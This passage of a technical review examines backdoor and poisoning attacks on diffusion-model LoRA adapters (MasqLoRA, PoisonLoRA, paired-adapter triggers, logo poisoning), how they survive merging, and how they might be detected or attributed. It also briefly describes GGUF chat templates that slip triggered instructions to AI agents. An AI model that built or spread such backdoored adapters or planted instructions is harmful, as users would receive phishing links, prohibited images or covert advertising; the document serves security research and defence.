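All of these attacks require the victim to install a replacement model or encoder. An adapter reaches people more easily, but it must also perform its advertised function, and its low rank limits how it can change the model. Lyu and colleagues designed MasqLoRA to work within these constraints and presented it at CVPR 2026, a major computer vision conference. The car adapter that draws a cat for "a cool car" comes from their paper.

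Lyu and colleagues failed to make such an adapter with ordinary data poisoning, in which they mixed cat images captioned "cool car" in with the car images. The target appeared in only 5.4% of triggered images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The adapter still generated cars about as well as one trained only on cars.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call semantic conflict. The base model has learned that a cool car is a kind of car, so the text encoder gives the two phrases similar vectors. Some training examples push the adapter to produce cars for vectors in this region and others push it to produce cats. Linear algebra shows why this is hard to satisfy. If $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change to one layer, then

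$$\Delta W c_{\text{cool car}} - \Delta W c_{\text{car}} = \Delta W\,(c_{\text{cool car}} - c_{\text{car}})$$

The difference in brackets is small, but the layer's output has to change enough to turn a car into a cat. The adapter must therefore amplify this difference strongly while hardly affecting what the two phrases have in common. Lyu and colleagues compare a low-rank adapter to a low-pass filter, which lets slow variations through and suppresses abrupt ones. The adapter can easily learn to make all cars look like Lamborghinis, but has trouble learning to turn them into cats only when the prompt contains a particular adjective.

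Low rank probably does not fully explain the failure. EvilEdit separates "beautiful cat" from "cat" with a change of very low rank, and MasqLoRA also stores its backdoor in a low-rank adapter, so suitable weights evidently exist, but ordinary training does not find them. Adapter size alone is also unlikely to explain the failure. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the failed adapter had 15 million parameters and MasqLoRA had 28 million, but on SDXL the gap was proportionally smaller, at 180 million against 210 million, and the failure was just as clear.

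The 5.4% applies to a natural phrase that includes the name of the adapter's advertised subject, so it doesn't show that poisoning an adapter usually fails. A rare string such as "sks" has little existing meaning to override, and creators routinely attach such strings to new subjects with ordinary training. PoisonLoRA, the method that Chen and colleagues tested, had success rates of about 87% to 97% in one set of comparisons, and according to Liu and Zhang it changes only the denoiser.

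### Giving the trigger the target's meaning

MasqLoRA avoids the conflict by making the two phrases less similar before they reach the denoiser. The adapter changes the text encoder as well as the denoiser, and training adds the condition

$$T'(\text{trigger}) \approx T(\text{target})$$

where $T'$ is the text encoder with the adapter loaded and $T$ is the original. The word "cool" takes on the vector of "cat", and training also pushes it away from the vector of "car". The base model can already draw a cat from a cat's vector, so the denoiser no longer has to give opposite responses to nearly identical inputs.

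This is the same condition that Struppek and colleagues used, but stored in an adapter and applied to an ordinary adjective. When Lyu and colleagues enforced it too strongly, prompts for a plain car also began to produce cats.

They tested three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), each with 5,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a cool car" and 5,000 from "a photo of a car". The table gives averages over the three targets.

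| Measure | Ordinary car adapter | Adapter trained on mixed data | MasqLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Attack success, SDXL | 0% | 4.9% | 99.6% |
| CLIP score, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.36 | 32.26 | 31.42 |
| CLIP score, SDXL | 32.61 | 32.31 | 32.01 |
| FID, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | reference | 15.54 | 15.97 |
| FID, SDXL | reference | 15.49 | 15.79 |
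| LPIPS, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | reference | 0.117 | 0.118 |
| LPIPS, SDXL | reference | 0.114 | 0.117 |

The last three measures describe pictures made without the trigger. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. LPIPS estimates how different two images made from the same prompt and starting noise would look to a person. For both FID and LPIPS, the reference was the ordinary car adapter, and a lower score means the images are more alike.

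The failed adapter has almost no working backdoor, yet its pictures differ from the ordinary adapter's by nearly as much as MasqLoRA's do, so these differences would not reveal the backdoor. MasqLoRA's CLIP score is 0.94 points lower than the ordinary adapter's on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.60 points lower on SDXL, which a downloader who has only one of the adapters could hardly notice.

These figures are little help in judging how often the backdoor activates by accident. The clean images in the object test all came from one prompt, and Lyu and colleagues don't report how often the cat appears for "a fast car" or "a cool bicycle". Accidental activation is plausible, because when Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger, parts of the phrase were enough to produce the target until they adapted the training to prevent it.

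Poisoned samples made up 30% of MasqLoRA's training set. The attacker trains the adapter and so has no reason to keep that share small, unlike someone who has to insert pictures unnoticed into another person's dataset. Anyone who inspected the training data would probably notice that three in ten captions were wrong, but people who download an adapter usually see only the weights, and an attacker asked for the data could supply a clean set instead.

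Lyu and colleagues also hid triggers in adapters for six artistic styles, including pixel art and oil painting. The trigger was "high-quality", and the targets were six kinds of disturbing content, such as nudity, violence and gore. Success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranged from 75.1% to 88.1%, lower than in the car test. Many people add "high-quality" to prompts out of habit, so many would trigger the backdoor by accident, and somebody would probably report it soon.

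### How well the success rates hold up

*LoRango* (2026) studies pairs of adapters that seem harmless individually but produce a hidden target when a user loads both. It also reran several older attacks on SDXL for comparison. In those tests, MasqLoRA's success rate was 90.3% over 3,000 images, compared with the 99.6% that Lyu and colleagues reported. Chance would usually shift a result from that many images by only about one percentage point, so differences in the targets, prompts or training are more likely to explain the gap.

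The rerun may not be entirely independent. Its CLIP score for MasqLoRA on SDXL, 32.01, is identical to the published one, so some of the comparison figures may come from Lyu and colleagues' paper. The success rate is different, so it presumably comes from new images.

Results for the older methods vary even more between studies. Wang and colleagues tested them on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, as did Lyu and colleagues in 2026.

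| Method | Wang and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Lyu and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | *LoRango* test, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 98.4% | not tested | not tested |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 75.2% | 54.1% |
| Personalisation with the wrong pictures | 69.8% | 82.5% | 89.6% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 98.3% | 73.2% |
| MasqLoRA | not yet published | 99.8% | 90.3% |

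Huang and colleagues attack a model by personalising it with the wrong pictures. Each of the three studies reports the highest success rate for the method it introduced, including 98.7% for the adapter pairs in *LoRango*. Researchers usually know their own method best and spend more time getting it to work, so an attack's first published rate is better read as what it can achieve under good conditions. This is still the relevant number for a defender, because a real attacker would also tune the adapter. MasqLoRA is still dangerous even though its success rate was nine points lower in a rerun, because the backdoor still worked nine times in ten.

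Some of the variation may come from differences in how researchers judged the images. Wang and colleagues used an image classifier to count zebras, while Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of target. The MasqLoRA paper and *LoRango* both relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their agreement that MasqLoRA works on SDXL doesn't test Gemini's accuracy. Gemini is unlikely to confuse a cat with a car often, but the style results depend more on its judgment, because whether a picture counts as "horror" or "deformity" is partly a matter of opinion. A human check of a few hundred images would have helped.

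The narrow range of prompts is a bigger weakness. Lyu and colleagues generated thousands of images in the car test, but every triggered image came from one sentence with one trigger. The measured rate is precise for "a photo of a cool car", but the rate for a prompt like "two cool cars racing through Tokyo at night, neon lights" is unknown. The 100% for EvilEdit has the same limitation, although Wang and colleagues also show examples with longer prompts.

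### Newer generators

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, although FLUX adapters are now more common on at least one large platform. *LoRango* includes a small test on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, which use transformers instead of a U-Net. In that test, MasqLoRA succeeded in 20% of images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on FLUX, compared with 90% on SDXL.

Each of these figures comes from only 20 images, so the results on the newer models are four and five successes, and the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to over 40%. It is also unclear how much work went into adapting MasqLoRA to models that Lyu and colleagues had not designed it for. The *LoRango* pairs reached 95% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX, also with 20 images each, so a transformer does not in itself prevent hidden behaviour in adapters.

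*Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by applying the Rickrolling method to Stable Diffusion 3. This model reads each prompt with three text encoders: two versions of CLIP and a much larger language model, T5-XXL. One might expect this design to offer some protection, because if one encoder is altered, the clean ones still pass on the prompt's original meaning.

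The number of encoders Chen, Jeong and colleagues had to alter depended on what they wanted to change. Replacing a dog with another object took only the larger of the two CLIP encoders, and changing the style took both. Each attack succeeded 100% of the time. Replacing the entire scene required altering all three encoders, since the two CLIP encoders alone reached only 70%. Changing an action, such as turning "pointing" into physical contact, succeeded in only 76% of images even with all three altered. The researchers suspect that relations between objects depend more on the denoiser.

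They then repeated the attacks with LoRA adapters on the encoders and obtained almost the same rates, with 99% for objects and whole scenes, 100% for styles and 77% for actions. The adapters had at most 11.4 million trainable parameters, about 0.2% as many as the three encoders, so a small file can carry a text-encoder backdoor into a large modern generator.

MasqLoRA's 20% on the same family of models comes from a different task, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. Chen, Jeong and colleagues used a Cyrillic "o" as the trigger, which has no everyday meaning to compete with the target. MasqLoRA has to override the usual meaning of "cool car" while preserving "car" and the adapter's advertised function. Its low rate may mean that this competition between meanings is harder to resolve with several encoders, or only that the method needs adapting. Chen, Jeong and colleagues also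 cite TWIST, an earlier attack on FLUX that turned dogs into cats by altering one of the model's two encoders. A sharing site that hosts FLUX adapters has no good reason to treat them as safe.

### A strong response to a few words

A backdoor with a textual trigger usually has to change the model's response to a few words a great deal and its response to most others very little. Training tends to produce this pattern in the weights, and Liu and Zhang explain why. Each training example adjusts the cross-attention weights according to the vectors of the words in its caption. The surrounding words vary from caption to caption, and their effects partly cancel out. The trigger appears in every poisoned caption, so its effect accumulates, and the adapter's response to any word with vector $c$ is roughly

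$$\Delta W c \approx g\,(\bar c_{\text{trigger}}^{\top} c)$$

Here $g$ is the sum of the corrections from the poisoned examples, and $\bar c_{\text{trigger}}$ is the part of the trigger's vector that stays the same across captions. The formula has the same form as EvilEdit's, although this change comes from gradual training and EvilEdit's comes from a direct calculation. In both cases, the response is largest for words whose vectors resemble the trigger's.

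A defender can therefore look for the trigger without knowing the target. A program can feed words through the altered weights one at a time and record which produce unusually large responses. For a text encoder, it can measure how far the adapter moves each word's vector. MasqLoRA changes both components, so it can leave a trace in either. Liu and Zhang rebuilt 240 MasqLoRA adapters for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, and their scanner flagged every one.

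Lyu and colleagues suggest a narrower check, which compares how similar "car" and "cool car" are in the base model before and after the adapter is loaded. An ordinary car adapter hardly changed the similarity, but with MasqLoRA it fell sharply at the word "cool", in both the text encoder and the denoiser. They recommend testing common words associated with the adapter's subject. This takes little compute, but it would miss a secret trigger unrelated to the subject.

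A backdoor that changes the whole denoiser, as BadT2I does, may leave more evidence while the model is generating an image. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, compared ordinary and triggered prompts for several attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including BadT2I, EvilEdit and MasqLoRA. With triggered prompts, the attention, the latent and the predicted noise did not develop from step to step as they usually do. This evidence appears only when someone uses the trigger, whereas a strong response in the weights is present from the start.

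Harmless adapters also respond strongly to some words, so a strong response does not prove that there is a backdoor. Someone who trains "sks" to mean a particular dog repeats that word in every caption, and its effect accumulates as a trigger's would. The words to investigate first are those that produce a strong response but are not among the activation words in the listing. A backdoor may also have no fixed trigger words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an edit to the cross-attention weights that responds to a meaning, which users can express in many ways, so a scan that tests one word at a time may miss it.

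## What happens when a poisoned adapter is merged and reused

Adapters rarely stay as released, because users rescale, merge and re-upload them. Chen and colleagues cite a Civitai search for "lora merge" that returned 20,802 results in 2025. A backdoor can spread through these modified adapters only if it still works after each change.

### How adapters add up

Loading several adapters together and merging them into one file usually come down to the same sum. With $N$ adapters, each affected weight matrix becomes

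$$W' = W + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, \Delta W_i$$

where $\Delta W_i$ is the change stored in adapter $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength. *LoRA-Key* (2026), a paper on watermarking adapters, starts from this formula and concludes that a watermark must stay detectable in combination with arbitrary other adapters. A backdoor has to meet the same requirement. If adapter $p$ is poisoned and $c$ is the vector of its trigger, the layer's output is

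$$W'c = Wc + \alpha_p\, \Delta W_p\, c + \sum_{i \neq p} \alpha_i\, \Delta W_i\, c$$

The middle term is the hidden response, which shrinks in proportion as a user lowers $\alpha_p$. Adding other adapters doesn't change this term, but their responses to $c$ may shift the output. Switching to another base model replaces $W$ and also changes $c$ if the text encoder is different.

The other adapters' responses are often small. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, split an adapter's change into separate input directions $v_j$ with strengths $\sigma_j$, which gives

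$$\lVert \Delta W c \rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, (v_j^{\top} c)^2$$

An adapter of rank 16 responds to at most 16 independent directions in its input, while a token vector in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 768 dimensions. If the trigger's vector lies mostly outside those 16 directions, the adapter hardly responds to it. For example, there is no particular reason to expect a clean oil-painting adapter to interfere with a trigger about clothing.

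However, the sum describes one layer, and the model makes a picture by applying many layers over many steps. Halving the hidden response therefore does not halve how much of the logo appears.

### A backdoor built to last

The most detailed evidence on persistence comes from Chen and colleagues' PoisonLoRA, published at CCS 2026, a major computer security conference. It has two kinds of payload, or hidden behaviour. One ties a common concept to something the attacker wants to promote. In the tests, "sportswear" produced clothes with a Nike logo, and another everyday word put a phishing link in the picture. The other lets anyone who types a secret key use a hidden function, such as generating prohibited images.

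Chen and colleagues based their poisoned files on popular Civitai adapters and trained them for DreamShaper, a community derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most local tests used 500 images per setting. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to check many of the images, and people rechecked those it rejected.

Some models draw the Nike logo even without a poisoned adapter, so its frequency has to be compared with a baseline. DreamShaper put the logo in 13.8% of its "sportswear" images with no adapter and in 4.4% to 11% with clean adapters. The phishing link never appeared with clean adapters.

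PoisonLoRA was designed to withstand rescaling and merging, so its results show what a determined attacker can achieve. They are weak evidence of how other attacks, such as MasqLoRA, would fare. The older methods in the comparison do not help to predict this either, since none exceeded 7.4% even before merging.

### Turning the strength up or down

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of five adapters that carried the phishing payload. The prompts contained the adapter's public activation word. The last column shows how often the link appeared when the trigger was absent.

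| Adapter's advertised style | Success at strength 0.5 | At 0.8 | At 1.0 | At 1.4 | Link without trigger at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy landscapes | 0% | 90% | 98% | 84% | 14% |
| Heroic fantasy illustration | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Line art | 0% | 4% | 98% | 88% | 48% |
| Oil painting | 0% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| 3D rendering | 0% | 96% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The trigger's success rate jumps as the adapter's strength increases, even though the weights change smoothly. With the line-art adapter, it rose from 4% at strength 0.8 to 64% at 0.9 and 98% at 1.0. Someone who tests this adapter at half strength will find nothing, even with the right trigger, but a later user at full strength will still get the link.

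High strength has the opposite effect and can expose the backdoor. At 1.0, the link appeared without its trigger in only 2% of images for each of the five adapters, but at 1.5 it appeared in 66% of the line-art adapter's images. A tester could therefore set the strength well above the recommended value and look for an object that keeps appearing when the prompts don't ask for it. At 1.4, the chance of seeing the link at least once in ten ordinary prompts would be more than 99% for the line-art adapter and about 78% for the fantasy landscape adapter.

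This test takes little effort, but Chen and colleagues did not evaluate it as a detector, and it would work less well on other payloads. The logo, for example, appeared without its trigger in at most 10% of images at any strength. One secret-key payload's success rate fell from 100% at strength 1.0 to 6% at 1.5, so a tester should try ordinary strengths as well.

### Moving to another base model

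An adapter fits only base models whose matrices have the right shape. On other compatible models, the poisoned adapters worked almost as well as on DreamShaper. The brand and phishing payloads succeeded in 94% to 100% of images on three base models available on Civitai, and in 83% to 100% on four others at Liblib.

The base model doesn't explain all of the difference between the two sites. With DreamShaper, the phishing adapter reached 100% on Civitai but only 88% on Liblib. Each figure comes from 100 images, and the sites may run their image software with different settings.

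Such transfer is unsurprising between closely related models, because the adapter adds the same change to similar weights and receives similar prompt vectors. The learned token with the hidden teapot also survived a switch between related models. These results don't show that a backdoor would survive conversion from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an unrelated design such as FLUX, where the old adapter can't simply be loaded.

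On Civitai, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with all five samplers tested (a sampler is the procedure that removes noise step by step). But the rate of accidental activation of the brand payload varied by sampler, from 8% to 24%, so a tester who sees no stray logos with one sampler may see several with another.

### Merging with a clean adapter

In their main merging test, Chen and colleagues combined a poisoned oil-painting adapter with a clean one for anime-style characters. They varied the merging ratio and the activation words in the prompt. Every prompt in the table contained the hidden trigger.

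| Payload and ratio (poisoned : clean) | Trigger only | With the poisoned adapter's activation word | With the clean adapter's activation word | With both activation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, 1 : 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| Phishing, 1 : 1 | 76.0% | 97.6% | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| Phishing, 1 : 1.5 | 29.4% | 75.2% | 21.8% | 72.8% |
| Secret key, 1 : 0.66 | 88.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 88.4% |
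| Secret key, 1 : 1 | 80.4% | 83.2% | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| Secret key, 1 : 1.5 | 46.4% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 50.2% |

Giving a clean adapter more weight in a merge weakens both the poisoned adapter's hidden function and its advertised style. *AutoLoRA* (2025), which proposes a more selective way of combining adapters, notes that simple linear mixing suppresses the performance of each adapter.

For the phishing payload, the words in the prompt matter as much as the ratio. At a ratio of 1 to 1.5, the attack's success rate was 21.8% when the prompt contained only the clean adapter's activation word and 75.2% when it contained only the poisoned adapter's. *LoRAtorio* (2025), another study of combined adapters, offers a likely explanation. It found that a model with an adapter stays closer to the base model when the prompt lies outside that adapter's subject. The activation word brings the prompt within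 that subject, which is also the setting in which the hidden response was trained.

This makes merged files harder to check, because the uploader may list only one activation word, or a new one, while the poisoned adapter responds best to a word from a listing two merges back. Tests should include the activation words of every adapter known to be in the merge. The secret-key payload depended much less on activation words, with a spread of only about seven points at 1 to 1.5.

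Merging also made the secret-key payload easier to notice, because it appeared without the key in 4% to 10% of images. Chen and colleagues think this might not alert a casual user, but that seems optimistic. Someone who makes 20 pictures has about a 56% chance of seeing the prohibited content at least once if the rate is 4%, and about an 88% chance if it is 10%. The phishing payload never appeared without its trigger in this test.

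### Why five merges did not wear it out

In a separate test on Civitai, Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with a clean one, merged the result with another clean one, and continued in this way up to five times. They report success for both the brand and phishing payloads after two, three, four and five merges, and it was 100% every time. (The paper's abstract speaks of "more than 5" remixes, but the published results stop at five.)

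The chain used equal weights, whereas the single merge that lowered the rates to between 22% and 75% gave the clean adapter one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. At equal weights, the same local test gave a rate of 97.6% with the poisoned adapter's activation word, close to the result on Civitai.

The number of merges matters less than how the software combines the files. If each merge adds the new adapter at full strength, the poisoned adapter's weight $\alpha_p$ is still 1 after five merges, and the backdoor fades only if the added adapters' responses to the trigger happen to oppose it. If each merge instead averages the two files, that weight halves every time and is $1/32$, or about 3%, after five.

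Chen and colleagues do not give their merging formula, but their strength tests almost rule out repeated averaging. All five phishing adapters failed completely at strength 0.5, the strength they would have had after a single averaged merge. A success rate of 100% after five merges therefore implies that the poisoned adapter kept nearly all its original weight.

Results could differ in a community chain, where people choose merging ratios by eye and often turn down an adapter that dominates the picture. A phishing link must also stay legible to work. Chen and colleagues checked the link with text-recognition software in unmerged adapters but report no such check for merged ones, so some of the successes may show links with a wrong letter.

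### The upload test and the download count

Neither Civitai nor Liblib flagged the poisoned adapters that the researchers uploaded privately, and both platforms acknowledged the researchers' report without announcing a fix.

The paper also describes a pilot in which "benign-looking variants" of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. According to the caption to the download statistics, the downloaded adapter was harmless, and the researchers deleted it afterwards to avoid drawing users away from the original. The pilot is therefore consistent with the paper's statement that the poisoned files stayed private.

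The pilot therefore shows that a copy of a popular adapter can quickly attract users, but not that those users merged it or uploaded anything made from it. Chen and colleagues compare the spread of PoisonLoRA to that of a virus, but they tested only whether the payload survives merges they made themselves. How fast a poisoned adapter would spread depends on how often people reuse adapters, which none of these experiments measured.

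### Two harmless files that misbehave together

Merging also creates a problem that inspecting files individually cannot solve. In September 2026, *LoRango* reported that two adapters that look harmless alone can redirect images when loaded together. The prompt needs no trigger because each adapter acts as the trigger for the other. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% for either adapter alone.

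A clean result for each file therefore does not show that the combination is safe. Testing a suspect adapter with a few random partners would not help much either, because in a test with four matched pairs, mismatched partners activated the hidden behaviour in only 0.5% of cases. The matched pairs still produced it in 87% to 99% of images when four unrelated adapters were also loaded, and in 95% to 100% after a move from SDXL to its derivative RealVisXL.

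A sharing site can't test every combination of adapters. The 221,304 Civitai adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's dataset form about 24.5 billion pairs. Many of these are incompatible, but the rest would still be far too many to render. The check has to happen after someone has chosen a combination, either on the user's computer or at the service that generates the images. Anyone who publishes a merged file can test that file as a whole.

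When loaded alone, the adapters still produced the target in 2.8% of pictures, or about one in 36. That is abnormal, since their clean counterparts never produced it, but a fault this rare looks like one of the random mistakes that image generators make anyway.

### Finding the adapter responsible

When a stack of adapters produces an unwanted picture, the user or the site needs to know which file to remove. This is hard to work out because the adapters' effects on the image do not simply add together, even though each adapter has its own term in the weight sum. For example, because of the softmax in cross-attention, a strong adapter can reduce the effect of a weak one.

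The blog post *Four Failed Experiments in LoRA Attribution* describes several shortcuts that failed on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its author stacked a sketch style adapter, a Pokémon character adapter and a backpack adapter. One method estimated their strengths from the model's internal activity. The true values were 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, and the estimates were 0.73, 0.14 and 0.05, so the method was roughly right for the dominant style but far too low for the other two.

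Another method traced the error in a marked part of the picture back to the adapters' weights. It divided responsibility almost equally among the three and never ranked the Pokémon adapter first for a Pokémon. A third method, which removed an adapter halfway through generation to save time, identified the most influential adapter in only 3.75% of cases. This was worse than guessing, probably because all the adapters had already shaped the layout of the half-finished image. The post also describes an attempt to reuse calculations from the early layers, which failed because the adapters changed those layers too.

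These were small experiments by one person, with 10 to 30 images in several of the tests, so better shortcuts may exist. The post recommends removing one adapter at a time and regenerating the whole picture from the same noise. For a stack of five adapters, this takes six pictures per prompt, including the original, compared with 32 for testing every subset.

Removing adapters one at a time can still mislead a tester. If two adapters in the stack descend from the same poisoned file, each may contain enough of the backdoor to produce the target alone. The target then still appears when either one is removed, so both seem harmless. A matched pair needs both adapters to produce the target, so removing either one makes it disappear. A tester who stops after the first removal will identify only one of the two.

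Comparing four versions of the same picture helps with pairs. *LoRango* defines the interaction between adapters $A$ and $B$ as

$$I = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0$$

where $y$ is some measurement of the image and the subscripts show which adapters are loaded. Let $y$ be 1 if the target appears and 0 if it does not. When only $A$ is poisoned, $I = 1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0$. When the target needs both adapters, $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The result should be averaged over many prompts and noise samples, because one picture can go wrong by chance.

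Once somebody has merged several adapters into a single file, a poisoned one can't be taken out unless the originals are still available. A watermark that survived the merge could help trace the poisoned adapter. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AuthenLoRA*, train a watermark into an adapter so that its images carry the mark, but an attacker would have no reason to add one. Even a correct attribution may identify someone who unknowingly merged a poisoned file, and finding that file's original creator would require a record of the files it was made from.

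### Cases outside research

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone outside research distributing an image adapter with a hidden trigger trained into it. The documented attacks on model-sharing sites use more ordinary methods.

The nearest recent case involves language models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The number of victims may be lower, since one person can download a file several times. Two of the files had a Windows remote-access program attached after the weights. The other three used the chat template, a short program that formats a user's messages for the model, to slip in instructions for AI agents. A phrase in the user's message activated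 these instructions, but this trigger was written in the template rather than learned by the network.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but an identical copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another distribution site, with 173 downloads shown. Similarly, removing a poisoned adapter from one site would not remove its other copies or its remixes.

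Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and surplus data, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights. The sharing sites would also struggle to find one because their moderation relies heavily on what uploaders disclose, as Qiu and colleagues point out. People who use a secret key have no reason to report the backdoor, and those who see an unexpected logo may blame the base model, which sometimes draws logos unprompted.

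The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist. It is stronger evidence against a large and conspicuous attack, because people would probably have complained if a phishing link kept appearing in thousands of users' pictures. Attackers may also have had little need for trained-in triggers while ordinary malware in a model file still works.

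## Poisoned training images and fine-tuning services

In most of the attacks so far, a dishonest creator trains a backdoor into an adapter and publishes it. An honest creator can also end up with a bad adapter if someone plants pictures in the training set or the company running the training adds something of its own. Fine-tuning services also have reason to distrust their customers, since a customer can use training to undo restrictions in the company's model.

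### A training job from upload to finished model

A shop owner who wants pictures of her own backpack on mountains and beaches might collect 20 images, 12 of them her own photographs and eight from the web, and hire a service to train a model on them. Black Forest Labs, the company that makes FLUX, introduced its own service of this kind in *Announcing the FLUX Pro Finetuning API* (2025).

According to Black Forest Labs' guide from late 2025, the customer uploads 1 to 20 images in a ZIP file and can add a text description for each. By default, the service writes the captions itself and uses "TOK" as the activation word. When training ends, the customer uses an identifier to request pictures from the finished model. The guide's functions also let her start a job, follow its progress, and list, inspect and delete her models, but none of them downloads the weights.

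| Step | Who could tamper | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting pictures | Whoever published the web pictures, or now controls their addresses | The shop owner, by looking at all the pictures together |
| Writing captions | Whoever supplied the captions or trained the automatic captioner | The shop owner, if she can see the captions |
| Upload and screening | Someone with access to her account or the service's storage | The service, or the shop owner if she can compare checksums |
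| Training | The service, one of its employees or an intruder | The shop owner, if she gets the weights, or the service's own auditors |
| Hosting | The service, which can replace the model or rewrite prompts | The shop owner, but only from the pictures she gets back |

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) cites an attack that poisons the model that automatically captions training images. The model then puts false descriptions into other people's training sets, without the attacker having to alter the customer's pictures. But automatic captions also offer some protection, because they replace any misleading captions that came with pictures from the web.

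An attacker can also reach shares of the training data in a small personalisation job that would look unrealistically high in research on large datasets. Controlling 5% of a web-scale dataset takes millions of planted pictures, but 5% of the shop owner's set is one picture. If all eight of her web images came from the same planted source, they would make up 40% of the set.

### A logo without a trigger word

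Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Silent Branding Attack* that planted training images can make a model advertise a brand in response to ordinary prompts. They first fine-tuned SDXL on images of the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. When they asked for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every picture. The training loss explains this well, because if no word in the captions accounts for the toy, the model can lower its loss by drawing it whatever the prompt asks for.

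The attack uses a logo instead of a toy. An automated editing program blends the logo into objects such as a bag or a chair in existing pictures, matching the style of each picture, and leaves the captions unchanged. A model trained on these pictures has no trigger, so it has no backdoor in the strict sense, and a scan for trigger words will find nothing. But anyone who generates enough ordinary pictures with the model will see the logo.

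Jang and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of pictures from Hugging Face. The first was a selection of 3,000 images made with Midjourney, a commercial generator. People use sets like this to improve a general model. The second was a set of 78 tarot cards for teaching a model a style. The researchers invented eight logos that were new to SDXL, trained adapters on the poisoned sets, and used a program to check 100 new pictures from each model for the logo. They did not ask for a logo in any of the prompts.

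| Share of training pictures with the logo | Generated pictures with the logo, Midjourney set | Generated pictures with the logo, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

Even when every training picture contained the logo, fewer than half of the generated ones did. The true figures may be lower, because people confirmed only 85% of the logos that the program reported. If that rate applies evenly, a reported 45% would fall to about 38%. The program can also miss heavily stylised logos, which would make the true figures higher.

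An attacker can realistically poison 100% of a dataset only by publishing the whole dataset. Jang and colleagues envisage a company offering an attractive free dataset on a sharing site, where users download it and train on it without noticing the logo. For pictures collected from many places, the 25% row is a better guide, though even that is high. If 10.5% of pictures show the logo, a user who checks four sample pictures has a 64% chance of seeing no logo. With 20 pictures, the chance falls to 11%.

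The poisoned models otherwise worked normally. The match between prompt and picture fell from 0.314 to 0.313 on the Midjourney set, and the likeness to the tarot style fell from 0.880 to 0.872. The attack also worked on other base models. FLUX models trained on the poisoned sets drew the logo in 23.88% and 33.88% of pictures, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 models in 27.63% and 44.88%. Jang and colleagues caution against ranking the models by these figures, because the models differ in design and image resolution.

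Adding a trigger lets the attack work with far fewer poisoned pictures. In one version, only the captions of the poisoned pictures contained the phrase "4K, high quality". In another, the logo appeared only on backpacks. With 5% of the Midjourney set poisoned, the logo appeared in 45.5% and 48.5% of triggered pictures, about as often as when every picture was poisoned without a trigger. With 1% poisoned, the rates were 6.5% and 8.5%. Few or none of the clean pictures come with the trigger, so they no longer weaken the model's association between the trigger and the logo.

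This is a problem for someone who wants to sell backpacks, but the percentages may not carry over to a set of 20 images. The logo appears in 150 images if 5% of a set of 3,000 is poisoned, but in only one if the set has 20. One example may not be enough to teach the model the logo, and Jang and colleagues did not test sets smaller than the 78 tarot cards.

They also trained new models on pictures generated by poisoned models. The new models drew the logo about as often as if someone had poisoned the same share of their training pictures directly. Based on the figures in the table, if a model draws the logo in half its pictures, a second model trained on those pictures would draw it in about a quarter of its own, and a third trained on the second's pictures would draw it in about a tenth. The logo therefore becomes rarer with each generation unless people prefer the pictures that contain it.

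*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) extends this kind of poisoning to unified autoregressive models, which handle both text and images and generate pictures piece by piece rather than by removing noise. The triggers were common words such as "cool" and "tasty", and the poisoned pictures differed from clean ones only by a local edit, such as an added anarchy symbol. Poisoning 1% of the data could be enough to plant the backdoor.

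A trigger can also be visual. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) deals with ControlNet, an add-on that lets a user guide the composition with an edge map or another simple image. In each poisoned training pair, the guide image contains a mark and an unwanted picture replaces the correct result. Testing such an add-on with clean guide images will not activate the trigger, however many prompts are tried.

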